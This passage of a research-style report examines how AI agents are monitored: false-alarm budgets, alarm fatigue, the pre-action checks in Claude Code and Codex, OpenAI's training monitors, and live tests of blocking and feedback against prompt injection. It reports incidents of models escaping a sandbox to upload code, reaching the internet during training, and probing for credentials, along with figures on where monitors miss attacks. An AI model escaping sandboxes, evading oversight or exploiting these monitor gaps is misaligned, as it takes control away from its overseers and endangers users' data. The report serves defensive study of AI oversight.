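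The guarantee also holds only on average over the possible sets of calibration runs. With 99 runs and a budget of 10%, a developer could easily end up with a true false alarm rate of 7% or 13%. *PrefixGuard* used the same budget with 718 successful customer-service runs, and its average false alarm rates in the test were 10.8% to 13.1%, depending on the horizon. Sadhuka and colleagues use a stricter guarantee, which keeps the rate within budget for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. For a budget of 0.1% and 95% confidence, it requires about 3,000 harmless runs.

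All of these methods require new runs to resemble the calibration runs, as if the two sets had been shuffled together. A new model, tool or type of customer can break that condition. In *RESCUE*, one robot monitor with a target of 5% had a false alarm rate of 26.5%. Even when the condition holds, the budget is an average over all harmless runs. If a tenth of a company's harmless runs involve server maintenance, a monitor could flag half of those and none of the others and still meet a 5% budget.

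A false alarm budget doesn't determine how much harm the monitor catches, how early it catches it, or how many of its alarms are real. Feng and colleagues instead set the threshold for their phone agent so that the expected share of proposed actions that are both harmful and executed stays below a budget such as 1%. But if only 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, a system that lets everything through meets a 1% budget. The budget also applies to each action, so it allows an average of one harmful action in every two 50-action runs.

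Feng and colleagues give more weight to calibration data from the apps that people use most after deployment. This weighting can correct for a change in how often people use each app, but not for a new kind of attack within an app. They also split the data into blocks of consecutive steps, because neighbouring steps resemble each other.

### What false alarms do to reviewers

With the monitor in the first example, a person who takes five minutes to review each alarm would spend about 37 hours on false alarms for every real one. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01% per step, they would spend about half an hour. Someone who has dismissed several hundred alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one without reading it properly.

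Ignored alarms would change the calculation of whether to wait. If the person ignores half of all alarms, an immediate alarm at a 2% risk costs 0.98 for interrupting harmless work plus 1 for the harm that goes ahead anyway. The total of 1.98 is almost the same as the cost of having no alarm.

The direct evidence on alarm fatigue comes mostly from other fields. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, cite a 2017 study of trust in warning systems to support the claim that repeated false warnings make people less willing to respond. They also cite a 2022 study of security analysts, *99% false positives*, on the effort of investigating false alarms. Users of Claude Code approve the great majority of permission prompts, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Both findings are consistent with alarm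 fatigue, but they don't show that previous false alarms were the cause, because people may also approve prompts to finish sooner.

Yan and colleagues found that, in four combinations of current agent monitors and test sets, 39% to 58% of alarms were false. The share would probably be far higher in a company's ordinary work, where unsafe runs are rarer. About half of the runs are unsafe in the test set used for two of the four combinations.

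Sorting the alarms by the monitor's score would do little to help reviewers find the real ones first, because real and false alarms had similar scores. The 27 alarms that the monitors scored as least risky included 12 false ones. A random selection of 27 would contain between 12 and 13 on average, since 239 of the 510 alarms were false.

Yan and colleagues trained a separate model to find the false alarms, using 40 runs per combination that people had verified as safe and a larger number of unlabelled alarms. The verified runs never triggered an alarm, so they differ from the safe runs that did. The training adjusts for this by shifting the safe examples towards the kind of run the monitor flags. Of the 27 alarms the model ranked as most likely to be false, an average of 22.7 were false across three training runs.

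This is a clear improvement, but a company couldn't safely dismiss those alarms without reading them, since about four of the 27 were real. On a larger test with 4,054 alarms, 94 of the roughly 200 ranked as most likely to be false were actually false, compared with 66 for the best earlier method of this kind, so more than half were real. The model also has to process a batch of alarms together, so it can help people work through a backlog but can't decide whether to stop an agent before its next action.

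## Where do deployed systems place their checks?

Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor agents in everyday use, where almost every action is harmless and people can read only a few alarms. Neither company fully reviews every step. Their fastest checks run only on actions that could do damage, just before the agent carries them out, while slower monitors cover longer stretches of a run.

### Claude Code: a check before risky actions

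Auto mode, the system that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code, lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because a developer can review those edits later through version control. A monitor checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and most other actions before they run.

In the customer-data run, the monitor would therefore probably not run at step 3, the best moment to ask about customers' names. It could next act at step 5, by blocking the attachment if the earlier tool calls showed what the file contained.

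The monitor works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same record and reasons before deciding. On real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions. But it also wrongly cleared about five of the 52 real cases of overstepping, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

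When auto mode blocks an action, the run continues. The agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry and needs no human attention. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. The monitor also runs when an agent delegates work to another agent and when the results come back, but it can only attach a warning to the results.

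Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that a team at one customer, Gusto, found at least one block in roughly 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026. Some of those blocks were presumably false alarms, so the figure measures how often auto mode intervenes but not how accurately.

Anthropic has since given the monitor more facts about what an action would affect. Before a command that could discard code changes, the monitor now sees which changes the user hasn't committed. Before an upload, it checks whether the destination is public.

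Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the monitor by inserting attacks into real coding runs. After Anthropic made changes of this kind, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users choose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

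Two outside assessments are less favourable. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test with 128 written scenarios, in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. The breakdown implies that 51 of the missed actions never reached the monitor, so over two-fifths of the misses resulted from where Anthropic placed the check rather than from the monitor's judgement. The monitor missed 64 of the 91 that reached it. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, partly because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the report's public version.

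### Codex: a review at the edge of the sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews requests to go beyond those limits. OpenAI lists network requests, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites among the actions that trigger a review. The reviewer considers what the user wants, the security policy and the likely effect of the action, then approves the request or denies it with a reason.

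In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone without Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Auto-review thus denied 0.07% of all actions. If denials were independent, a run of 50 actions would have about a 3% chance of at least one denial, compared with 18% at auto mode's false alarm rate. The comparison is rough because the companies sampled different work, but it shows how much a sandbox can reduce interruptions by leaving fewer actions to judge.

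Trębacz and colleagues also found that Auto-review denied 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. Users approve almost everything, so some of those denials may have been right, and 0.9% is only a rough false alarm rate. OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test the reviewer thoroughly, so the miss rates come from constructed cases.

Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, tested both products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. According to Anthropic, 5.8% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, compared with 19% when the agent had full access. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. Because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own, the test provides little evidence about how well auto mode's monitor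 works. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

### Monitors that read the whole run

Auto mode and Auto-review decide on one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that instead follows a run as it develops. OpenAI built it after a model trained for long tasks misbehaved during internal use. In one case, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so it could upload code to GitHub. OpenAI argues that checks on individual actions can't track what a model intends over a run that lasts hours or days.

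The new monitor looks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, and OpenAI lets the user resume the work if the alarm was false. In the GitHub case, a pause at any point during that hour would have prevented the upload. Such a monitor can therefore act at the signal step, well before the last preventable step.

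Another OpenAI monitor, which covers coding agents used by the company's staff, checks actions after the agents have taken them. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. None triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. That is about seven a day, few enough for the safety and security teams to review.

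The monitor also flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish 100% recall, because the monitor may have missed cases that employees didn't notice either.

### From an alert to a halt

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the broader system that followed. Classifiers first read the agent's own activations at every token, whereas the research prototypes described earlier read an outside model's activations. If a classifier finds something worrying, more powerful automated investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists three layers of automated review above the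 classifiers, followed by a human response.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system raising a concern. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, staff let the evaluation continue after the alert.

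OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of somebody deciding to stop a job. The output also halts if the central system fails.

Deciding to stop a job can take much longer. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a case from 20 September in which an agent in training gained limited internet access. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. Control Room can shorten only the part of such a delay that follows the decision. OpenAI's software now stops a job automatically, without waiting for a decision, when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

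At the target speeds, people could take about an hour to halt a run after the monitor flags a concern. That would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, where the first intrusion came 19 hours after an agent shared working credentials, but it would be too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, assigns different safeguards to different stages of a model's life. As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it can't yet count on a model's alignment to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. At that stage OpenAI relies more on alignment and on checks such as Auto-review, though it still monitors all use of its most advanced models. After public release, OpenAI adds investigations that can combine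 evidence from several accounts.

### The setups compared

| Setup | What the monitor reads | When it runs | What it can do | Who gets the alarm, and when | Position in a harmful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | User's messages and agent's tool calls | Before risky actions | Block, with a reason | The agent at once, the user after repeated blocks | Usually from the boundary to the last preventable step |
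| Codex Auto-review | The requested action, in light of the user's intent and the policy | Before an action leaves the sandbox | Approve or deny, with a reason | The agent at once, sometimes the user | Usually from the boundary to the last preventable step |
| OpenAI's monitor for long runs | The whole run so far | During the run | Pause the session | The user, during the session | From the signal step |
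| OpenAI's monitor for staff coding agents | Coding runs | After the actions | Raise an alert | Safety and security teams, afterwards | After any harm |
| OpenAI's monitor for training and testing | Activations, actions, available reasoning and the full sequence | Classifiers at every token, investigators after a flag | Page staff, or stop the job if the model reaches the internet | Three teams, with a 30-minute target for the alert | Often just after the boundary, but before later harm |

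The next table gives the published rates for the two checks that run before an action. A miss is a dangerous action that the monitor allowed, except in the last row, which counts whole runs.

| Check and measure | Kind of cases | Number of cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, harmless actions blocked | Real staff traffic | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, overstepping missed | Real sessions | 52 | 17% |
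| Auto mode, attempts to send data out missed | Constructed | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, commands from the study of paid testers missed | Constructed | 1,053 | 11% |
| Auto mode, Apollo's attacks missed | Constructed, inserted into real runs | Not given | 7%, down from 12% |
| Auto mode, overstepping missed in the outside test | Constructed | 142 | 81% |
| Auto mode, acceptable actions blocked in the outside test | Constructed | 111 | 19.8% |
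| Auto-review, user-approved requests denied | Real staff traffic | Not given | 0.9% |
| Auto-review, overstepping missed | Constructed | Not given | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, prompt injections missed | Constructed | Not given | 0.7%, or 9.8% with deletions and data tampering included |
| Auto-review, harmful runs with no action denied | Constructed | Not given | 3.9% |

The only miss rate from real work is 17%, higher than any from the companies' constructed tests. The rate in the outside test is much higher still, so a miss rate depends on which actions the testers include and which they count as unauthorized.

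### Do these monitors act on precursors?

The two checks that run before an action can stop some precursors because the companies treat those precursors as violations in themselves. Anthropic's rules forbid an agent from searching credential stores for usable tokens, disabling logging or changing its own permissions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* includes similar rules against probing for credentials and weakening security, but the reviewer applies them only to actions that need approval.

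Any of these actions may come several steps before the damage. In effect, the rules move the boundary back to the signal step, so the monitor doesn't have to predict what the agent will do next. In a case like PocketOS, it would only have to judge whether the agent is allowed to look for another token, not whether it will later delete a database.

Such rules also stop some agents that would have used the token harmlessly. Anthropic stops fewer of them by exempting standard ways of obtaining credentials. Someone also has to think of the precursor before a rule can forbid it. A company could hardly forbid its agents to read customer emails or save working files, so steps 1 to 4 of the customer-data run would probably pass both checks.

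OpenAI's monitor for long runs comes closest to letting evidence build up over many steps. But it checks whether an agent is getting around a limit, which is a narrower task than estimating how likely a run is to end badly. The customer-data agent never tries to get around a limit, so even this monitor might not pause it before step 5.

### Why the most thorough checks come last

Checking every action before it runs takes a lot of reviewing because so many actions are harmless. Over 90% of the actions in OpenAI's sample never left the sandbox, and checking those too would have required nearly 14 times as many reviews. Training can involve far more activity than ordinary use. 日本時事新聞 mentions that OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem.

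Both companies save money by starting with a cheap check. In auto mode, the first stage clears more than 90% of harmless actions, and only the remaining actions need slower reasoning. The second stage gets almost the same input as the first, so the software can reuse most of the earlier computation. OpenAI's training monitor runs its expensive investigators only on activity that the classifiers flag. Even so, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

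Anthropic exempts routine edits from checks partly to avoid delay. OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents its staff use is too slow to run before each action, though the company hopes a faster version could eventually do so.

However, reading more doesn't always improve a quick check. Anthropic's monitor did worse on cases of overstepping when it was given the agent's explanations and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested, so Anthropic included the user's messages. Anthropic regards monitors that read an agent's reasoning as a complement to this one, since they can detect harmful intent behind actions that look innocent.

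Human attention is the other limit. In Anthropic's study, the paid testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same throughout. This is a good reason to send most alarms to the agent first and involve people only when it can't resolve them.

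## What should a monitor do at each stage, and does it prevent harm?

An alarm doesn't have to end a run, or even stop an action. Early signs are usually weak evidence, so a monitor that acts on them must respond mildly to avoid disrupting a lot of harmless work. The response may still not prevent the harm, because agents sometimes react badly to being interrupted.

### Six responses to a warning

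The table lists the main options from mildest to harshest, with a place for each in the customer-data run.

| Response | Effect on the agent | Cost if the run is harmless | Use in the customer-data run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | None | Storage | Step 2: note that the agent has read personal details |
| Watch more closely | None, or a short delay | Computing time | Step 4: make sure the next check reads any attachment |
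| Ask the user | Waits for an answer | An interruption | Step 3: ask whether the working file needs customers' names |
| Hold the action | Waits for a further check | A delay | Step 5: hold the attachment while someone opens it |
| Block the action | Has to find another way | A retry, or a failed task | Step 6: refuse to send the file |
| End the run | Does nothing more | The whole task | After step 6: only if the agent tries to send the file by another route |

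The monitor treats a run and its benign twin the same way in the first four steps. Recording and watching have almost no effect on the twin, and a question at step 3 takes its user a few seconds to answer. Ending the twin's run at step 3 would leave that user without the summary.

Asking the user to approve an action prevents harm only if the user rejects harmful actions. A user who is trying to steal data would approve the theft. Even honest users approve nearly every prompt they see, so frequent prompts may provide little protection.

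### When to continue, ask and stop

Gu and colleagues use the three landmarks to schedule rewards for training a monitor. The last column applies this schedule to our example, where the signal is at step 3, the boundary is at step 5 and the last preventable step is step 6.

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or any step of a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 and 2, and all six steps of the twin |
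| From the signal until just before the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | 3 and 4 |
| At the boundary, if harm is still at least a step away | −1 | 0 | +1 | 5 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 | None |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 | 6 |

Once the signal has appeared, asking the user is best, but stopping the agent still earns half a point because it prevents the harm. From the boundary onwards, stopping is best, and the score for asking falls as the harm approaches. At step 6, asking scores the same as doing nothing. This makes sense if users tend to approve without reading, but otherwise it seems harsh, because the file can't leak while the agent waits for an answer.

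The training compares each response only with other responses to the same prefix. If one attempt asks at step 3 and three others continue, the first scores two points above the others' average. A monitor scored on the whole run could lose credit for correctly continuing at step 1 because it missed the leak at step 6. Gu and colleagues tested single-step scoring on a model with no earlier training as a monitor. It reduced the share of unsafe runs missed or flagged too late from 31.5% to 26.4%, but raised the share of safe runs flagged from 26.6% to 29.9%, so part of the improvement came from intervening more readily.

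The schedule has a weakness in how it treats questions. A needless question costs as much as a needless stop, although it does much less damage. Suppose that a share p of the runs with a given prefix have passed the signal and the rest are safe. On average, asking scores

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

and continuing scores 1 − 2p. Asking is therefore better only when p is above 50%. If a needless question scored 0.8 instead of −1, asking would be better whenever p was above about 9%.

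In practice the threshold is lower than 50%, because the training gives equal total weight to steps that need an intervention and steps that don't. If one step in five needed an intervention, the threshold would be roughly 20%. This weighting still doesn't account for how little a question disrupts the agent. A developer who wants early questions and late stops should probably assign them different penalties in training.

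### A threshold for blocking and another for holding

Lin and colleagues' monitor estimates two risks before each action. Immediate hazard is the chance that the action would itself cause harm, and prefix risk is the chance that the run is heading towards a hazard. Fixed thresholds on these two scores determine the response, so the monitor isn't trained to choose one directly.

Because a single prefix-risk score is unreliable, the monitor smooths it in two ways. One is a running average,

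mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)pₜ,

where p is the latest prefix-risk score and β sets how much weight the past gets. The other, r, is the plain average of the last few scores. The monitor then combines both averages with the immediate-hazard score h:

S = 1 − (1 − w₁h)(1 − w₂m)(1 − w₃r),

where the w's are weights. S is high if any one of the three is high. The monitor blocks the action if h reaches a strict threshold, holds it if S reaches a second threshold, and otherwise lets it through.

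Here is how this could work on the customer-data run and its twin, with settings I invented for illustration. Suppose the monitor reads attachments and has learned the best possible scores from equal numbers of both runs. Let β be 0.5, r cover three steps, and the weights be 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The monitor blocks at h = 0.9 and holds at S = 0.4.

| Step | S in the harmful run | Response | S in the twin | Response |
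|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | Pass | 0 | Pass |
| 3 | 0.05 | Pass | 0.05 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.14 | Pass | 0.14 | Pass |
| 5 | 0.45 | Hold | 0.10 | Pass |
| 6 | 1 | Block, because h is also 1 | 0.06 | Pass |

The monitor holds the attachment at step 5, and if someone wrongly releases it, the block at step 6 still prevents the leak. With a hold threshold of 0.1, the monitor would hold both runs at step 4, before they differ.

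Holding and blocking differ less in the actual system. Lin and colleagues describe a hold as a conservative intervention, but their procedure ends after either response, and they count both as interventions. They don't test whether someone could check a held action and let the run resume, which is the main reason to separate holding from blocking. The immediate-hazard score matters most. Without it, the share of unsafe runs flagged on ASSE-Security fell from 77.2% to 37.5%.

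### Does blocking work when the agent can react?

Most evidence on early detection comes from replayed records. Gu and colleagues train their monitor on such records. If the monitor lets the agent continue, it sees the next recorded action, and if it asks a question or stops the agent, the replay ends. Nobody answers the question, and the agent never gets to try another route. A "prevented" harm in such a test means only that the monitor objected in time. Their tests also count a question as an intervention only if the monitor rates the risk at 50 or higher, so we can learn little from the results about cautious early questions.

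Zheng and colleagues tested their monitor on live agents. It checks each tool call before it runs. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent receives a message prompting it to reconsider, then continues. In AgentDojo, agents handle tasks such as email and banking while an attacker plants instructions in what they read. AgentDyn has longer tasks and includes some helpful third-party instructions. AgentHarm contains openly malicious requests and harmless tasks.

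| Test | Attack success without the monitor | With it | Harmless tasks completed without the monitor | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Average of the two | 23.2% | 5.3% | 81.5% | 78.7% |
| AgentHarm (a score for malicious behaviour, instead of attack success) | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9% | 52.8% |

On average across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, attack success fell by 77.3% and task completion by 2.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that blocking can prevent harm in live runs, but results differed greatly between the two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, the monitor stopped nearly all attacks without reducing task completion. On AgentDyn, it stopped just over half, and task completion fell by 6.6 points, perhaps because a monitor that treats outside instructions as suspicious will also block some useful ones. On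 AgentHarm, agents failed about a quarter of the harmless tasks they would otherwise have completed.

False alarms caused some of these losses. An earlier version of the monitor, trained without a correction for overcaution, had an attack success rate of 0.9% on AgentDojo, compared with 1.2% for the corrected version. But agents completed only 85.3% of their tasks with the earlier version, compared with 90.7% with the corrected one.

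Lin and colleagues also ran a live test, with GPT-5.1 as the agent. Without a monitor, 9 of the 48 unsafe cases ended safely (18.75%), and the agent completed 49 of the 52 harmless tasks (94.23%). With their monitor, 35 unsafe cases ended safely (72.92%), and the agent completed 47 harmless tasks (90.38%). With Mou and colleagues' monitor, 32 unsafe cases ended safely and the agent also completed 47 harmless tasks. In a test this small, a difference of three cases is not enough to show which monitor is better.

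The setting was also artificial, with simulated tools and runs of at most six steps. The listed false alarm target was 60% of safe runs, which would be far too high for everyday use. Much less harmless work was lost than that target suggests, but it is unclear how well the monitor would do with a lower target.

Forty of the 100 cases involved planted instructions, as did all of AgentDojo's attacks. In such cases the harmful action usually has nothing to do with the user's task, so blocking it doesn't interfere with the task. The customer-data leak is harder to handle, because the agent has to send the message and only the attachment is wrong.

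### Give the agent a reason or end the run?

Mou and colleagues compared two responses to an unsafe tool call, using the same monitor to detect it. One response ends the run, and the other returns the monitor's analysis to the agent before the call executes, so the agent can choose a different action. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the share of the user's tasks the agent completed.

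| Agent and test | No monitor | End the run | Return feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.2%, 26.9% | 1.0%, 20.8% | 1.2%, 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.6%, 42.6% | 1.1%, 36.5% | 1.8%, 42.7% |
| GPT-4o, Agent Security Bench | 82.3%, 12.5% | 5.5%, 2.8% | 6.8%, 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Agent Security Bench | 95.3%, 18.8% | 5.8%, 4.0% | 7.3%, 30.0% |

Returning feedback prevented almost as many attacks as ending the run and preserved far more work. GPT-4o completed more AgentDojo tasks with feedback than with no monitor at all, probably because the feedback brought it back to the user's task after an attack had distracted it. The version that ends the run also has a separate filter for suspicious input, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of feedback. Both agents are old, and newer ones may respond differently.

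The content of the feedback mattered too. In another test with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 7% of the time when Qwen2.5-14B received the full analysis and 26% when it received only a safety rating. The full analysis covers whether the request is harmful and whether the action seems to come from an attack. In the customer-data run, an agent told that "the attachment contains customers' addresses" would know what to fix. If it were told only "unsafe action", it might drop the summary or send the same file another way.

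An agent that receives feedback can also try again, which it can't do if the monitor ends the run, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to take feedback into account. Ending the run is therefore safer when an agent keeps trying to get around a block, or when there is good evidence that it is pursuing a harmful goal.

### How an accurate alarm can spoil a run

A monitor can predict failure well and still make the outcome worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail at its task. On tasks not used in training, the model gave a step from a failed run a higher chance of failure than a step from a successful run about 94% of the time. They then let it interrupt three agents, up to three times per task, whenever the predicted chance of failure was above 60%.

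They tried two kinds of interruption. One undid the last action and let the agent try again. The other let the action go ahead and added a warning that it might lead to failure, ending "Please reconsider your approach." They tested each kind with and without a correction for overconfident predictions, making four versions. The table gives each agent's success rate alone and with the version that worked best for that agent.

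| Test | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA (research tasks with tools) | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Interruptions never improved results on the first two tests, and they lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by more than 25 points on each. They helped a little on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed on their own, so there were few successful runs to disrupt.

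An interruption can rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. Let p be the share of runs that fail without the monitor, r the share of those that it rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly on its own. With the monitor, it gained 7 answers and lost 11. That makes r about 17% and d about 19%, so interruptions would have paid off only if the agent failed more than 53% of the time. It failed 42% of the time, and the monitor cost it four correct answers.

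Some of these gains and losses may be due to chance, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next even without an interruption. That makes r and d too high, but it shouldn't bias the overall change much.

Individual runs show how interruptions can make an agent fail on a question it could already answer. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, the agent first gave the right answer, "Gweilo". After three interruptions it reconsidered and answered in Chinese characters, which counted as wrong. On another question, the same agent immediately identified which star of "Roseanne" appears in "Scream 2". The monitor interrupted, the agent started a search, which triggered another interruption, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of questions that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

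Better prediction would have a limited benefit. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would add 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA, while running the agent twice and always choosing the better answer would add 7 to 11. But choosing the better of two runs can't undo many harmful actions, such as sending out customer data.

These results measure task failure, which can happen without harm. If the monitor blocks the message at step 6 and the agent then gives up, the task has failed but the data hasn't leaked. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how much false alarms disrupt harmless runs than about whether blocks prevent harm. If interruptions spoil a fifth of the harmless runs they affect, a monitor that interrupts 10% of harmless runs will spoil 2% of all harmless runs, in addition to any delay it causes.

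A warning that arrives after the action can't prevent an irreversible harm, and an earlier warning works only if the agent responds well. Vasudev and colleagues also tried longer, tailored warnings, which improved Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but reduced MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%. Mou and colleagues found that more detail helped, perhaps because their feedback identified a specific unsafe action, while Vasudev and colleagues' warnings mostly told the agent to doubt itself.

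### The right response depends on the cause

An alarm can correctly predict that an agent will fail and still prompt a response that can't prevent the failure. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a coding agent fails: the problem may be too hard for most models, the model may be weak, or the particular attempt may have gone wrong. The same model is likely to succeed on another attempt only in the third case.

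Shi and Assunção analysed 3,492 runs by seven models on 500 software problems. Monitors that read the partial run ranked a failed run above a successful one about 62% of the time. A score based only on how often other models had failed on the same problem did so 92% of the time. When they combined that score with the identity of the model, adding the monitors' information from the run brought no measurable improvement.

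This explains why restarting a run after an alarm may achieve little. Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Nine in ten of its failures are then on hard problems, where a second attempt succeeds only 10% of the time. A monitor that recognises hard problems would predict most failures, but it would recommend restarts where they rarely help.

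Early alarms from one such system saved computation without fixing many failures. Stopping unpromising runs early reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4%, according to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026). But Shi and Assunção report that restarting from scratch after the system's alarms raised the success rate by only 0.2 points.

When an alarm is about harm, the response should also depend on what triggered it. If the monitor has noticed only that the task combines private data with a message to an outsider, the alarm is based on the kind of task, not on anything the agent did in this run. There is then little reason to block the next action, but it makes sense to check every outgoing message in such tasks. If the monitor finds customers' addresses in the attachment, it can block that attachment and tell the agent what to remove.

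### Trials that vary only the timing

None of this shows how much the timing of an intervention matters. The live tests by Zheng and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Mou and colleagues compare monitors or responses, and a monitor that intervenes earlier may also intervene more often or in different runs.

Vasudev and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of timing. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time alone, 51% with the usual interruptions, and 53% when interruptions could come only after step 5. On ALFWorld, undoing actions at any point raised the model's success rate from 5.8% to between 6.9% and 7.9%, but undoing them only late in the run lowered it to 4.3%. Waiting therefore seems to help when the agent is usually right and hurt when it is usually wrong. But forbidding early interruptions also reduces their number, so the results don't separate the effect of timing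 from the effect of interrupting less often.

They also report that in every spoiled run, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps if left alone, and they recommend not interrupting that early. That advice is sensible for short questions, but the finding describes how quickly those agents would have finished. It doesn't compare early and late interruptions of the same run.

A proper trial would start from saved copies of the same run. In the customer-data run, researchers could ask the same question about customers' names at step 3 in some copies, at step 4 in others and at step 5 in a third group, and leave the rest alone. They would do the same with the twin, then count the leaks and the finished summaries. A second trial could replace the question with a block, to separate the effect of timing from that of the response. The copies would have to restore everything that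 affects the agent, including the state of any random number generator, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp found easy to miss.

Such a trial would need many runs, because an agent's behavior varies from one run to the next. To reliably detect an increase from 70% to 80% in the share of leaks prevented, researchers would need about 290 harmful runs for each timing. The live test by Lin and colleagues had 48 unsafe cases in total.
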